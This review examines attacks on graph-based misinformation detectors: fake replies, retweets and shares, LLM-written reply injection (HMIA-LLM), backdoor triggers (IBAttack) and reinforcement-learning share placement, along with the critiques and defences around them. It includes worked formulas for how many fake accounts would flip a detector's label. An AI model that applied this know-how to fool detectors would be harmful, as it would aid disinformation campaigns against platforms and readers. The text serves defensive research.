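# Faking replies and retweets to fool misinformation detectors, and whether edge-wise consistency training protects them

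## How detectors use replies and retweets

Misinformation detectors automatically sort posts and news items into true and false, sometimes with further classes such as "unverified". Early detectors relied on hand-picked features, such as the wording of a post or the profile of its author. Many later ones also look at who replies to the post, what the replies contain, and who shares it. Such a detector is a trained classifier that takes a graph as input. The graph's nodes are posts, users or articles, and each edge links two of them, such as a reply and the post it answers.

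Detectors use replies and retweets because people's reactions can contain information that the text lacks. A false claim in the style of a news agency may read like a true one, while the people answering it ask for a source or link to a debunking. But anyone with an account can reply, and some people fake replies and retweets on purpose. In *Towards Propagation Uncertainty*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed a protection called edge-wise consistency training, in which the detector learns to judge how reliable each edge (a reply or retweet connection in its graph) is. Assessing the attacks or the protection requires knowing what a detector computes from its graph and how reliable the edges are before anyone tampers with them.

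### One set of records, several graphs

A platform's records give each post's author, time and text and, for a reply or retweet, the post it responds to. Detectors arrange these records in different ways. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared the main designs in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* and observed that records of sharing are key to all of them.

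A *propagation tree* covers a single item. The source post is the root, direct replies and retweets are one level below it, and responses to those are one level further down. The detector takes one tree as input and returns one label.

A *user–post graph* covers all the items at once. It has users on one side and posts or articles on the other, with an edge from each user to everything that user has shared. The detector labels individual nodes in this graph, and two articles end up close together when the same people share them.

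The *news engagement graph* drops the users and links articles directly. *DECOR* (Wu and Hooi, 2023) builds it from a table E with one row per user and one column per article, where each cell counts how often that user reposted that article. The edge weights are A = EᵀE, so the weight between two articles is the product of each user's two counts, summed over all users. A user who shared the first article twice and the second once adds 2 to the weight, and a user who shared only one of them adds nothing. Wu and Hooi keep only users with at least three engagements. In their data, two fake articles tend to have more users in common than their popularity would predict, and a real article paired with a fake one tends to have fewer. A detector can use this pattern without analyzing the articles' text.

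A single retweet can therefore appear in all of these graphs, as a new leaf in a tree, a new edge between a user and an item, and a slightly heavier link between articles.

### From a tree to a label, by hand

The usual tool for reading such graphs is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a representation of each node, that is, a list of numbers, by combining it with the representations of the node's neighbours. In the common variety called a graph convolutional network, one layer is

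H′ = σ(ÂHW).

H has one row per post, holding that post's features. W is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix Â represents the graph, with each post also linked to itself so that it keeps some of its own features. Its entry for posts i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if they are linked and 0 otherwise, where d is a post's number of links, including the one to itself. Dividing by √(dᵢdⱼ) stops a post with a thousand replies from producing enormous values.

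Take a source post with three direct replies, and give each post a single feature: +1 if it doubts the claim, −1 if it endorses it, 0 if it does neither. The source post has 0, replies A and B express doubt (+1 each), and reply C endorses the claim (−1). Let W be 1. The source post has four links and each reply has two, so the source's weight on itself is 1/4, a reply's weight on itself is 1/2, and the weight between the source and any reply is 1/√8, or about 0.354. One layer gives:

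- source: 1/4 × 0 + 0.354 × (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.354
- A: 1/2 × 1 + 0.354 × 0 = 0.5
- B: 0.5, by the same sum
- C: 1/2 × (−1) + 0.354 × 0 = −0.5, which σ turns into 0

The detector then combines the posts into one vector for the whole tree, a step called the readout. The most common readout is mean pooling, which averages over the posts: (0.354 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.338. A final classification layer converts the pooled vector into a probability for each label.

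If one edge changes so that C replies to A instead of the source, and all the text stays the same, the source and A have three links each and B and C have two. The source becomes 1/3 × 1 + 1/√6 × 1 = 0.742, more than double its earlier value, because C's endorsement no longer reaches it. A falls to 1/3 − 0.408, which is negative and so becomes 0. B stays at 0.5 and C stays at 0, so the average is now 0.310. Moving one reply changed the source's representation a great deal but the pooled value only a little, because the changes at the source and at A partly cancelled. A second layer would carry C's endorsement to the source through A, since each extra layer extends a post's reach by one hop.

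Mean pooling also gives every post equal weight, so a throwaway reply counts as much in the average as the source post.

### BiGCN: reading the tree in both directions

The worked example treats each edge as running in both directions. Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020) argued in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* that this loses the order in which people responded. Their model, BiGCN, became a standard baseline and the starting point for a good deal of later work, including the model of Wei and colleagues.

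BiGCN runs two networks on the same tree. In the top-down network, each post receives features from the post it responds to, which follows the claim along a chain of responses. In the bottom-up network, each post receives features from its direct responses instead. In the example with three direct replies, the top-down network passes the source's features to A, B and C, while the source keeps only its own features. The bottom-up network collects features from all three replies at the source and leaves the replies unchanged.

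Each network has two layers with separate weights. The input features are scores for 5,000 words, with high scores for words that are frequent in a post but rare elsewhere. After each layer, BiGCN appends the source post's features from the previous layer to every node, which makes up for the source's otherwise small share in the average. It then averages the node features in each network, joins the two resulting vectors and classifies the result. In every training pass over the data, it also deletes a random 20% of the edges, a technique called DropEdge. Bian and colleagues used DropEdge to reduce overfitting and did not present it as a defence.

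In ablation tests, every version of BiGCN did better with the source post's features appended than without them. Neither direction alone reliably beat a single graph with two-way edges, but combining the two directions always did. BiGCN does not estimate whether an edge is genuine. Once the tree is recorded, an edge's weight depends only on the number of links at each end.

### Does the pattern of spread give false items away?

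Much of the confidence in structure comes from one large study, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which followed about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, involving some 3 million people. A cascade is an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it. Six fact-checking organisations supplied the verdicts. The study measured each cascade's size (the number of users), depth (the longest run of retweets from the origin), maximum breadth (the most users at any one depth) and structural virality (the average distance between pairs of nodes). Structural virality is low when everyone retweets one broadcaster and high when the content passes from person to person.

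False news scored higher on all four measures. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and they never went deeper than 10 retweets, while false ones reached 19. Removing suspected bots did not change the conclusions. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) also reported higher structural virality for fake news on the Chinese platform Weibo.

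These measures depend on one another, though. A cascade that reaches more people has to become broader or deeper, whatever it is about. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared false and true cascades of equal size in the same Twitter data, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The same controls left clear differences between cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, so the method was capable of finding them. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander explains that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but that stories which do reach 100 people spread in much the same way whether they are true or false.

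This is a problem for detectors. They can still use cascade size, but that signal arrives late, after the damage is done, and mean pooling discards much of it by dividing by the number of posts. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) provides some contrary evidence. It analyses individual retweets rather than whole cascades, and the differences it reports between true and false rumours held up after controlling for total cascade size.

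More recent work suggests that the kind of response matters as much as its shape. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, compared posts on X that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility ones. The low-credibility tweets spread faster, though they did not necessarily get more engagement overall. Li and Gao attribute this faster spread partly to X's ranking formula, which adds up predicted likes, retweets and replies, so many quick reactions can make up for missing replies. If they are right, the trees that a detector learns from depend partly on the platform's settings. X changed those settings in 2026, cutting the published weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0. Li and Gao labelled tweets by the site they link to and did not check individual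 claims.

Results from Reddit are messier. *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) sorted image cascades by machine-assigned labels. Cascades flagged as misinformation averaged 2.58 posts, barely more than the 2.32 for cascades with no flag. Only cascades flagged as both misinformation and AI-generated were much larger, at about 27 posts. It is hard to draw a general rule about the shape of misinformation cascades from these results.

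### The datasets

Most of the published evidence on graph-based detectors comes from six datasets. Weibo, Twitter15 and Twitter16 consist of rumours with their retweets and replies. The Weibo labels come from the platform's misinformation reports, and the Twitter labels come from debunking sites such as Snopes. PHEME contains Twitter rumours about nine news events. Researchers normally train on eight events and test on the ninth, which is harder than a random split. PolitiFact and GossipCop are the two parts of *FakeNewsNet* (2018), which took verdicts from fact-checking websites and collected the matching Twitter activity through the platform's search interface.

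| Dataset | Items | Labels | Posts per item (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 4,664 | 2,313 false, 2,351 true | 816 |
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | non-rumour, false, true, unverified (370–374 each) | 223 |
| Twitter16 | 818 | the same four labels (203–205 each) | 251 |
| PHEME | 2,402 | 638 false, 1,067 true, 697 unverified | 44 |
| PolitiFact (graph version) | 314 | fake, real (about equal) | 131 |
| GossipCop (graph version) | 5,464 | fake, real (about equal) | 58 |

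Labels sometimes differ between papers. Some work calls the "true" class in Weibo "non-rumour", and *Rumor detection based on Attention Graph Adversarial Dual Contrast Learning* uses PHEME with two classes, rumour and non-rumour, so an accuracy on "PHEME" can refer to two different tasks. The graph versions of PolitiFact and GossipCop are much smaller than the original collections, which *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection in Tweets* (2021) puts at 1,056 and 22,140 articles. In GossipCop, the fake stories come from the fact-checking site and the real ones come from a single entertainment outlet, E! Online, so a detector could do well by recognising the outlet's style.

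BiGCN reached accuracies of 96.1% on Weibo, 88.6% on Twitter15 and 88.0% on Twitter16. The best earlier method in the comparison by Bian and colleagues reached 91.6%, 75.0% and 73.7%. The gains are large, but it is less clear how much of them comes from structure, since the nodes also contain the text of every reply.

A typical propagation tree is close to a star with a few busy branches. Cui and Jia (2025), in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, found that 65% of replies in Weibo, 71% in Twitter15 and 64% in Twitter16 answer the source post directly, and that only about one in ten of these direct replies gets an answer of its own. They attribute this to people's habit of mostly replying to the source and to platforms that sort replies by popularity.

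Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested directly whether the edges matter on PolitiFact and GossipCop. They compared five GNNs with a plain network that averages the features of all the posts and ignores the edges altogether. On GossipCop the plain network scored 90.8% and four of the GNNs scored between 91.2% and 91.7%. The fifth, GCNFN, reached 96.1%, but it also feeds text features in after its graph layers, so its lead says little about structure. On PolitiFact the plain network scored 74.3% and the GNNs between 70.5% and 82.7%, with wide margins of error. (The paper's text gives higher scores for the plain network than its results table, which would narrow the gaps further.)

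Karn and Jensen's more telling experiment was to scramble the inputs. When they rewired the edges at random, accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90%. When they kept the edges but shuffled the features between posts, two of the GNNs dropped to chance and two others held at around 80%, perhaps by detecting the size or density of the graphs. GNNs did pull clearly ahead on artificial data with noisy features and informative edges, so the architecture can use structure when it is informative. These two benchmarks have little structure to use, since over 75% of nodes are one hop from the root.

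If randomly rewiring the edges barely changes a detector's accuracy, a method for cleaning up edges has little room to show a benefit on the same data. Extra posts can still affect such a detector, because each new post adds its own features to the average.

### Edges that are wrong without an attacker

Retweets are the worst case because, as *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) explains, Twitter's data attribute each one to the original post, even when the user was retweeting someone else's retweet. If a second user retweets a post and a third user retweets the second user's retweet, the true path is a chain of three, but the data show a star. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2019) calls this an unavoidable limitation of the public data. Some of the flatness of the benchmark trees may therefore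 come from how Twitter records retweets, although Cui and Jia found the same flatness in replies, which do identify the post they answer.

Researchers can guess the missing paths, but their guesses differ. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, rebuilt over 40,000 of the cascades from the 2018 study. For each retweet they drew a likely parent at random, favouring accounts with many followers or accounts that had shared the item recently, and varied the balance between the two. For cascades of about 100 users or more, different reconstructions of the same cascade shared less than a fifth of all the edges found in either version. Depth, breadth and structural virality also shifted, with significant differences in 122 of 135 comparisons between methods. The depths that Vosoughi and colleagues reported rest on a similar reconstruction,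 which assumes that people retweet only from accounts they follow. That assumption is weaker now that half or more of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow.

The Reddit data have the opposite distortion. The average depth in every group is exactly one less than the average size, as one would expect if nearly every recorded cascade were a single line of reposts. The same behaviour could therefore look like a star on one platform and a chain on another.

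Missing posts also damage the graph. If a user deletes a reply in the middle of a thread, the replies below it lose their parent, and whoever assembles the dataset has to drop them or attach them somewhere else. Collecting only some of the posts has the same effect. Wei and colleagues describe the available graph as only a portion of the real one, with some annotations of the links fragmentary or subjective. The losses can also be uneven between fake and real articles. In the 2021 work on FakeNewsNet, a repeat download of the GossipCop articles recovered all 5,323 fake ones but only 15,151 of the 16,817 real ones.

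Graphs that link articles through their readers have a different problem, which would remain even if the records were perfect. Wu and Hooi point out that very popular articles share many readers whether or not they are true. A widely read hoax and a widely read factual report can therefore have a heavy edge between them, and a GNN will then mix their representations.

None of these collections labels which edges are correct. When a user saw an item in several places before sharing it, even the platform has to guess which edge is right. Any detector that learns which edges to trust must therefore do so without labelled examples.

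## What a manipulator can change, and what the studies assume

A manipulator changes a detector's graph on purpose, unlike missing posts and misattributed retweets, which damage it by accident, but can only do what the platform lets its users do. Researchers describe these limits in a *threat model*, which covers the attacker's goal, possible changes to the graph, knowledge of the detector, the limit on the attacker's resources (the attack budget), and how inconspicuous the attack has to be. These details matter because an attack that needs ten replies is a bigger threat than one that needs access to the training data, even if both fool the detector equally often.

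### Hiding a false item or discrediting a true one

A manipulator can use fake engagement to get a false item past the detector or to make a true item look false. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, tested both, and so did Zhu and colleagues with their attack, GAFSI. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting*, presented HMIA-LLM, which uses a large language model to write fake replies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SINCon*, built a defence against HMIA-LLM, an attack they describe as working in only one direction, making detectors classify rumours as non-rumours.

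All three are *evasion attacks*, in which the attacker changes only the input to a detector that is already trained. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns to give a chosen label whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, designed one called IBAttack, whose trigger is a set of extra replies. They say they chose the labels because attackers generally want rumours to escape detection. That fits Twitter16 and PHEME, where the chosen label is "non-rumour", but not Twitter15, where it is "false rumour" and the attack makes other posts look false.

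### Why most attackers may only add

An attacker who controls some accounts can use them to share the target item, which Wang and colleagues call a direct attack. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the target then shares posts from trustworthy sources. The account's new connections can make the target look more reliable to the GNN, even though the target itself has not changed. In a propagation tree, the attacker adds replies or retweets, each of which adds one node and one edge.

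Most of the studies rule out deletion. Attackers cannot remove other people's posts, and removing their own may achieve little because the platform may keep the record, as Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues point out. In a tree, deletion would also disconnect the replies below. Adding an edge between two existing posts can give one of them two parents, which breaks the tree structure. Adding a new reply at the end of a branch leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

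*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Structured Adversarial Learning*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, is an exception. Its attacker can remove the links between a rumour and the comments that oppose it, as well as buy followers, share normal posts and hijack honest users' accounts. Whether removing comments would work depends on where the detector gets its data. A platform could run the detector on its own stored records, which include deleted comments, but an outside researcher who collects the thread later would not see them.

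A ban on deletion may not protect the detector much, because adding fake replies can lower the score too. In the earlier example of a small tree, with two doubting replies and one endorsing reply to a source post, mean pooling gave 0.338. Deleting one doubting reply lowers this to 0.167. Adding one fake endorsing reply instead lowers it to 0.200, and adding two lowers it to 0.167, the same as the deletion.

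Some attacks add content that nobody could post directly. IBAttack generates each fake reply as a list of numbers, and the attacker would still have to find words that produce those numbers. Jin and colleagues leave writing coherent text to future work. EAT-GNN, which Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Efficient attack model targeting GNN-based rumor detectors*, also uses a neural network to generate the features of its fake nodes. GAFSI copies the text of existing posts and HMIA-LLM writes new text, so an attacker could publish the output of either.

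Altering the training data is the most demanding of these capabilities. Jin and colleagues let the attacker add posts to 5% of the training trees outside the chosen class and then relabel those trees. On Twitter16 this comes to about 25 trees, with roughly 25 extra posts in a tree of average size. Writing 600 or so posts is feasible, but to change the labels, an outsider would have to mislead the debunking sites that supply them or gain access to the dataset.

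### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the detector's architecture and learned weights, and can calculate which change would move the output most. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker knows only part of this, typically the architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows neither. These terms describe access to the model, so a black-box attacker may still have a lot of data.

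Wang and colleagues describe their attack as grey-box. The attacker knows what kind of GNN the detector uses but not its weights, so they train a *surrogate model* with the same architecture to practise on. The attacker also sees the entire graph, including the features and labels of the users and posts. Wang and colleagues consider this practical because social media data are public and existing methods can infer the labels.

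That argument is stronger for the graph than for the labels. People who spread a hoax usually know it is false, but this attacker also needs to know which of many other articles are true, to find accounts with a clean record. Fact-checkers have already labeled everything in PolitiFact and GossipCop, but not most of what people are sharing today.

GAFSI assumes the attacker knows less about the model, not even which kind of graph the detector uses. But the attacker still trains surrogates, and Zhu and colleagues describe only one data split for both detectors and surrogates, with 20% of the items for training. The attacker therefore seems to learn from the same labelled examples as the detector, which a platform's competitors, let alone its manipulators, would not normally have.

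Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, call their attack, SI2AF, black-box because the attacker doesn't know the detector's weights. But the attack learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on the target detector's verdicts on the target item and on related fake items. On a real platform, each trial would mean sharing something and checking whether the verdict had changed. Unless the platform published its verdicts, the attacker would have to guess them from a warning label or a fall in reach.

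Luo and colleagues criticise this kind of assumption. They argue that earlier attacks unrealistically depend on white-box access, user data that the attacker can modify, or a well-chosen surrogate. HMIA-LLM still uses some feedback. In the version Zhang and colleagues ran, the attacker stops adding replies to a tree once the detector classifies it as a non-rumour. This requires less than SI2AF does, since an attacker who could not see the classification could still post every reply the budget allowed.

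Yang and colleagues give their attacker the most knowledge, because they simulate it during the detector's training and let it use the detector's gradients. It can even add or remove a fraction of an edge, which no user can do. These assumptions are reasonable for training a more robust detector, but they are a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve.

### How the studies count success

Most of the studies report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of targeted items that the detector misclassifies after the attack. This fraction includes items that the detector already misclassified before the attack, so it can count errors that the attack did not cause.

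Zhu and colleagues report that a plain graph convolutional network misclassified 20% of fake PolitiFact items before the attack and 16% after they connected random users to the items. By the usual definition, this random attack had a 16% success rate, even though the detector made fewer mistakes than before.

A fairer figure counts only the items that the detector originally got right. If s is the reported success rate and e is the error rate before the attack, the attack must have flipped at least

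(s − e) / (1 − e)

of those items. UPFD-GAT, a tree-based detector that describes each account by its past posts, was wrong about 27% of fake PolitiFact items before GAFSI and 48% after it. The formula gives (0.48 − 0.27) / 0.73, or about 29%. This is a minimum, because an attack that accidentally corrects some old mistakes must have caused more new ones to reach the same total. The adjustment is smaller on GossipCop, where the detectors' error rates on fake items were between 2% and 10% before the attack.

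The formula for Zeng and colleagues' attack objective counts every target with a wrong label, although their phrase "successfully misclassified" could mean only posts that were classified correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues also count all misclassified targets. Jin and colleagues divide successful trials by total trials, but do not say how they treat items that a clean detector would already have put in the chosen class. For backdoors, they also report the *clean accuracy drop*, the accuracy the detector loses on data without the trigger. If the drop is small, an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the tampering.

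Fan and colleagues also report error rates for unattacked detectors, but these are not a second measurement of the problem. These rates, and the figures for several older attacks, match those of Zhu and colleagues almost entry for entry. Such close agreement would be surprising if Fan and colleagues had rerun everything, because they list 597 PolitiFact articles, while the graph version that Zhu and colleagues used has 314.

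*Accuracy under attack* is the detector's accuracy on a test set that includes manipulated items. Zhang and colleagues report it beside the accuracy on clean data. It can understate the damage because their attacker does not alter the non-rumours. On Weibo, the accuracy of GACL, a detector trained partly on altered trees, fell from 92.0% to 49.3%. If these figures cover the whole test set and half of that set is rumours, the entire loss of 42.7 points falls on the rumours, and the share of them that GACL catches must have dropped by about 85 points. An accuracy under attack of 49% therefore describes a very different outcome from an attack success rate of 49%.

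### Comparing the assumptions

The table gives the main settings of each attack. The details for HMIA-LLM are those that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Study | Goal | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | hide or discredit | the kind of GNN; the whole graph with labels | adds shares from existing accounts | 170 accounts (PolitiFact) or 1,600 (GossipCop), with 1 to 5 shares each |
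| Zhu and colleagues (GAFSI) | hide or discredit | labelled data for training surrogates | adds shares with copied text | one new post for every original sharer |
| Zeng and colleagues (SI2AF) | hide or discredit | the graph; the detector's verdicts during the attack | adds shares of the target and related items | the same numbers of accounts as Wang and colleagues |
| Luo and colleagues (HMIA-LLM) | hide | the tree; whether the verdict has flipped | adds replies written by a language model | up to 50 replies per tree |
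| Jin and colleagues (IBAttack) | force a chosen label | labelled training data | adds reply features; changes training labels | 5% of eligible training trees; 10% extra posts in training and 20% in testing |
| Yang and colleagues | hide | the detector and its gradients | adds follows and shares; removes opposing comments | about one edge's worth of change per node |

These budgets are hard to compare because they count different things. Wang and colleagues allow few new edges. If every account uses its full allowance, the attacker adds 350 shares to a PolitiFact graph that already has more than a million. That is an average of between five and six for each of the 62 targets. On GossipCop, the total is 3,000 shares for 1,547 targets, or about two each.

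The accounts are the expensive part. Wang and colleagues take them from real users in the dataset and label them only by their sharing history. "Bots" are users with one recorded share, "cyborgs" (accounts run partly by software) are users with more than ten, and "crowd workers" (people paid to take part) are users with more than twenty, all of real news. A manipulator would have to build up such histories or buy accounts that already have them. Wang and colleagues rate the cost of the three types as low, moderate and high but give no prices.

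GAFSI's budget is much larger relative to the item. A PolitiFact item in the graph version has about 130 sharers on average, so the attacker would need about 130 accounts to post once each, and half of the apparent sharers would then be fake. Zhu and colleagues took this budget rule from earlier work on attacking graphs in general, where researchers often let the attacker change as many edges as the target node has. The rule is a convenient way to scale an attack to its target, but it was not based on what campaigns can manage. GAFSI becomes weaker as the budget shrinks.

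The 50 fake replies in HMIA-LLM are few compared with the size of the trees that Zhang and colleagues used, which average 1,111 posts on Twitter and 816 on Weibo. But the smallest trees have only 10 posts, and if all 50 replies were added to one of those, they would make up 83% of the result. IBAttack avoids this by adding fewer posts to smaller trees. At test time, it adds about 50 posts to an average Twitter16 tree and about 6 to an average tree in its version of PHEME.

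All of these numbers come from conversations that were mostly over. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average tree covers about 66 days on Twitter and 103 on Weibo. A detector is most useful in the first hours, when a tree may have only a handful of replies and a few fake ones would make up much of it. Wang and colleagues also found that items with few sharers were easier to flip. A realistic attacker may therefore need far fewer posts than these budgets suggest, if the fake replies arrive early.

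Researchers also disagree about what makes an attack inconspicuous. Jin and colleagues noticed that posts in the same tree tend to have similar features, so they require each fake reply to resemble the post it answers. HMIA-LLM does nearly the opposite. Its prompt asks for a sentence on the same broad topic as the source post but with as little similarity in meaning as possible, and the model must try again if the similarity score exceeds 0.35. Its main measure for avoiding notice is the limit on the number of replies. A filter for off-topic replies might catch many of these messages but miss those of IBAttack.

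Wang and colleagues chose not to attack propagation trees, arguing that an attacker would need many accounts to share the target and that simple outlier checks would detect them. This is a fair objection to GAFSI, which doubles the number of sharers and fills the new posts with copied text. Zhu and colleagues list a less noticeable attack as future work. The objection is weaker for a handful of early replies, which any new post might receive.

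### Do real campaigns attack detectors?

Manipulation of social media is well documented. Yang and colleagues cite a 2013 case in which hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of an explosion at the White House, and the stock market briefly plunged. Wang and colleagues base their three types of account on earlier research into coordinated misinformation campaigns. *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media* states that platforms capture varied samples of attacks through automated and manual screening.

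None of this shows that anyone has tried to fool a graph-based detector. The hijackers had reason enough to take over a news agency's account because it gave them a trusted name and a large audience. Bought retweets put a post in front of more people, and friendly replies may help persuade them, whether or not a detector processes either. Researchers ran the attacks in the table on stored datasets, so the success rates are evidence that the detectors are vulnerable but don't measure how often people exploit the weakness.

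Such an attempt would be difficult to recognise from the outside. Yang and colleagues list sharing normal posts as one way rumour spreaders disguise themselves, and the indirect attack of Wang and colleagues uses the same behaviour. An account might share normal posts to look human to other users, to avoid a bot filter, or to change a GNN's classification. Better evidence would be a group of accounts that responds to the platform's decisions, for example by adding replies to a labelled post until the label disappears and then stopping.

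A campaign trying to reach an audience can also change a detector's input unintentionally, and the change will not always help the campaign. Wang and colleagues note that the bots and fraudsters around fake news give it a different pattern of engagement from real news. A detector can learn this pattern because the training data in these studies come from real platforms and probably contain fake accounts already, even when they are called "clean", which means only that the experimenters have not added more. Fake engagement that resembles an earlier campaign could therefore make an item easier to catch, whereas in the attacks in the table the manipulator chooses accounts, connections or text to make it harder to catch.

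How much an attacker would gain also depends on whether platforms use these detectors, and the attack studies offer little evidence on this. Wang and colleagues refer to "many deployed GNN-based fake news detectors" but do not name a platform that runs one. They also advise platforms to use a variety of models, since no single detector was the most robust in all of their tests. On a platform that did so, an attacker could fool one detector and still have the post labelled or removed.

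## Attacks that add shares between users and posts

In a user–post graph, a GNN classifies a post partly by averaging over the accounts that shared it. If accounts with good records share a false post, the average improves and the post looks more reliable.

Suppose a detector gives each account a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and labels a post false if its sharers average at least 0.5. A false post has four sharers, who average 0.9, and an attacker adds accounts that score 0.1. Four added accounts lower the average to (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.5, so the detector still labels the post false. A fifth lowers it to 4.1 / 9, or about 0.46, and the detector no longer labels the post false. If the post had started with 100 sharers with the same average, the attacker would have needed 101 accounts.

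In general, if n original sharers average a, the new accounts score b and the threshold is t, the attacker needs more than

n(a − t) / (t − b)

new accounts. The cost grows in proportion to the post's popularity, and also depends on the quality of the accounts. With accounts that score 0.3, the attacker would need nine to flip the four-sharer post, and accounts that score 0.5 or more could never do it. Using the median instead of the mean, a common way to resist outliers, would not help here. If all four original sharers score 0.9, the median also drops below 0.5 at the fifth account.

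Real GNNs average features rather than suspicion scores, and they also use the post's own text. A graph convolutional network (GCN) mixes that text with the neighbours' features. GraphSAGE, another common design, keeps the two separate until a later step, so new neighbours don't dilute the text directly. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so it could in principle give the new ones almost none.

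### Direct and indirect attacks

The example above is a direct attack. An indirect attack instead improves the records of accounts that have already shared the target.

Suppose an account's suspicion score is the fraction of false posts among everything it has shared, and each of the four original sharers has shared nine false posts and one true one. To flip the label, an attacker who controls all four must have each share nine more true posts, a total of 36 shares, compared with five for the direct attack. An attacker who controls three accounts needs 15 more true posts from each, and one who controls two needs 81 from each. With only one account, the attack is impossible because the other three keep the average above 0.67. An indirect attack therefore suits a campaign whose accounts did most of the early sharing.

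An indirect attack has the advantage of adding no shares to the target post, where a platform might notice them. Wang and colleagues therefore advise platforms to watch what else the accounts around a suspicious post are sharing. They also compared direct and indirect attacks on false posts with fewer than 10 sharers, using accounts whose shared news was less than 20% fake. Direct attacks worked better against GAT, while indirect attacks worked better against GCN and GraphSAGE.

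### The multi-agent attack

An attacker with 170 accounts and 62 target posts has more than 10,000 possible account–post pairs, and the effect of each new share depends on the others. Wang and colleagues search these combinations with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to higher rewards. They use three such programs, called agents. One controls bots and can add up to one new share per account, another controls cyborgs and can add up to three, and the third controls crowd workers and can add up to five.

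The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent proposes new shares for its accounts, and a central controller combines the proposals in fixed proportions.
2. The controller adds these shares to the graph, and the surrogate model classifies the targets again.
3. Once the agents have used up their budgets, they all receive the same reward for each target: +1 if the surrogate gets it wrong and −1 if it gets it right.

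The agents learn by Q-learning. The value Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow from adding share a to a graph in state s. Training moves these estimates towards

Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the graph after the addition, a′ is the next share and γ discounts later rewards. To estimate Q for an account and a post, a two-layer GraphSAGE network computes a vector for each. The agent passes both vectors through one more layer and takes their dot product. After training, it chooses the pair with the highest Q.

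Zhu and colleagues found that the search took an average of 52 seconds per PolitiFact item, compared with half a second for their own attack, GAFSI. EAT-GNN, the attack by Fan and colleagues, takes about five milliseconds. They report success rates between 90% and 96% on false PolitiFact items against GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

### What the success rates mean

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results on false PolitiFact items, except for the first column of figures, which comes from the accuracy they report for their surrogates and covers both true and false posts.

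| Detector | Error rate before the attack, all posts | Success rate, random edges | Success rate, multi-agent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13% | 45% | 92% |
| GAT | 14% | 14% | 33% |
| GraphSAGE | 20% | 13% | 28% |

The attack clearly beat random sharing on all three detectors, but only GCN's performance collapsed. Because these rates include errors the detector already made before the attack, the 28% for GraphSAGE may be only a little worse than its normal performance. It is also unclear whether the attack was tested on a detector it had not been trained against, because Wang and colleagues describe training three surrogates but no separate target detectors.

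Another problem with the main GAT result is that it may cover only posts that GAT was already unsure about. Wang and colleagues write that the attack succeeded on 33% of false PolitiFact posts that GAT scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and on 18% of the others. An average over both groups would be lower than 33%, but their main results also give 33%.

The 92% for GCN is hard to explain by dilution. Posts in the PolitiFact graph have an average of 1,850 shares, while the budget allows only five or six new ones per target. That could flip a post with a handful of sharers but would barely change the average for one with hundreds. Dilution also fails to explain the results on true GossipCop posts. Crowd workers alone made GCN misclassify 85% of them, even though these accounts had shared only real news and should have made the posts look more reliable. GCN's weights depend on how many links each node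 has, so the extra links may have changed its predictions regardless of who was sharing.

The attack did not always do better than adding random shares, either. It made GCN misclassify 31% of true PolitiFact posts, compared with 33% when Wang and colleagues added random shares.

Wang et al. call all of these attacks indirect, but this conflicts with their setup. An indirect attack needs accounts that have already shared the target, and accounts that have shared only real news cannot have shared a false target. They also define an action so that agents can add shares only of target posts. Zhu et al. and Zeng et al. both describe the attack as linking accounts to the target, which would make it direct.

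### Do expensive accounts work better?

Wang and colleagues found that crowd workers were the most effective account type for a given budget. However, they increased the budget by adding accounts, and a crowd worker can make five new shares while a bot can make only one. In the main experiment, the 100 bots could add up to 100 shares in total, as could the 20 crowd workers. Crowd workers alone did slightly better than bots alone against GCN on false PolitiFact items (86% versus 82%), but worse against GAT (8% versus 17%) and GraphSAGE (13% versus 16%).

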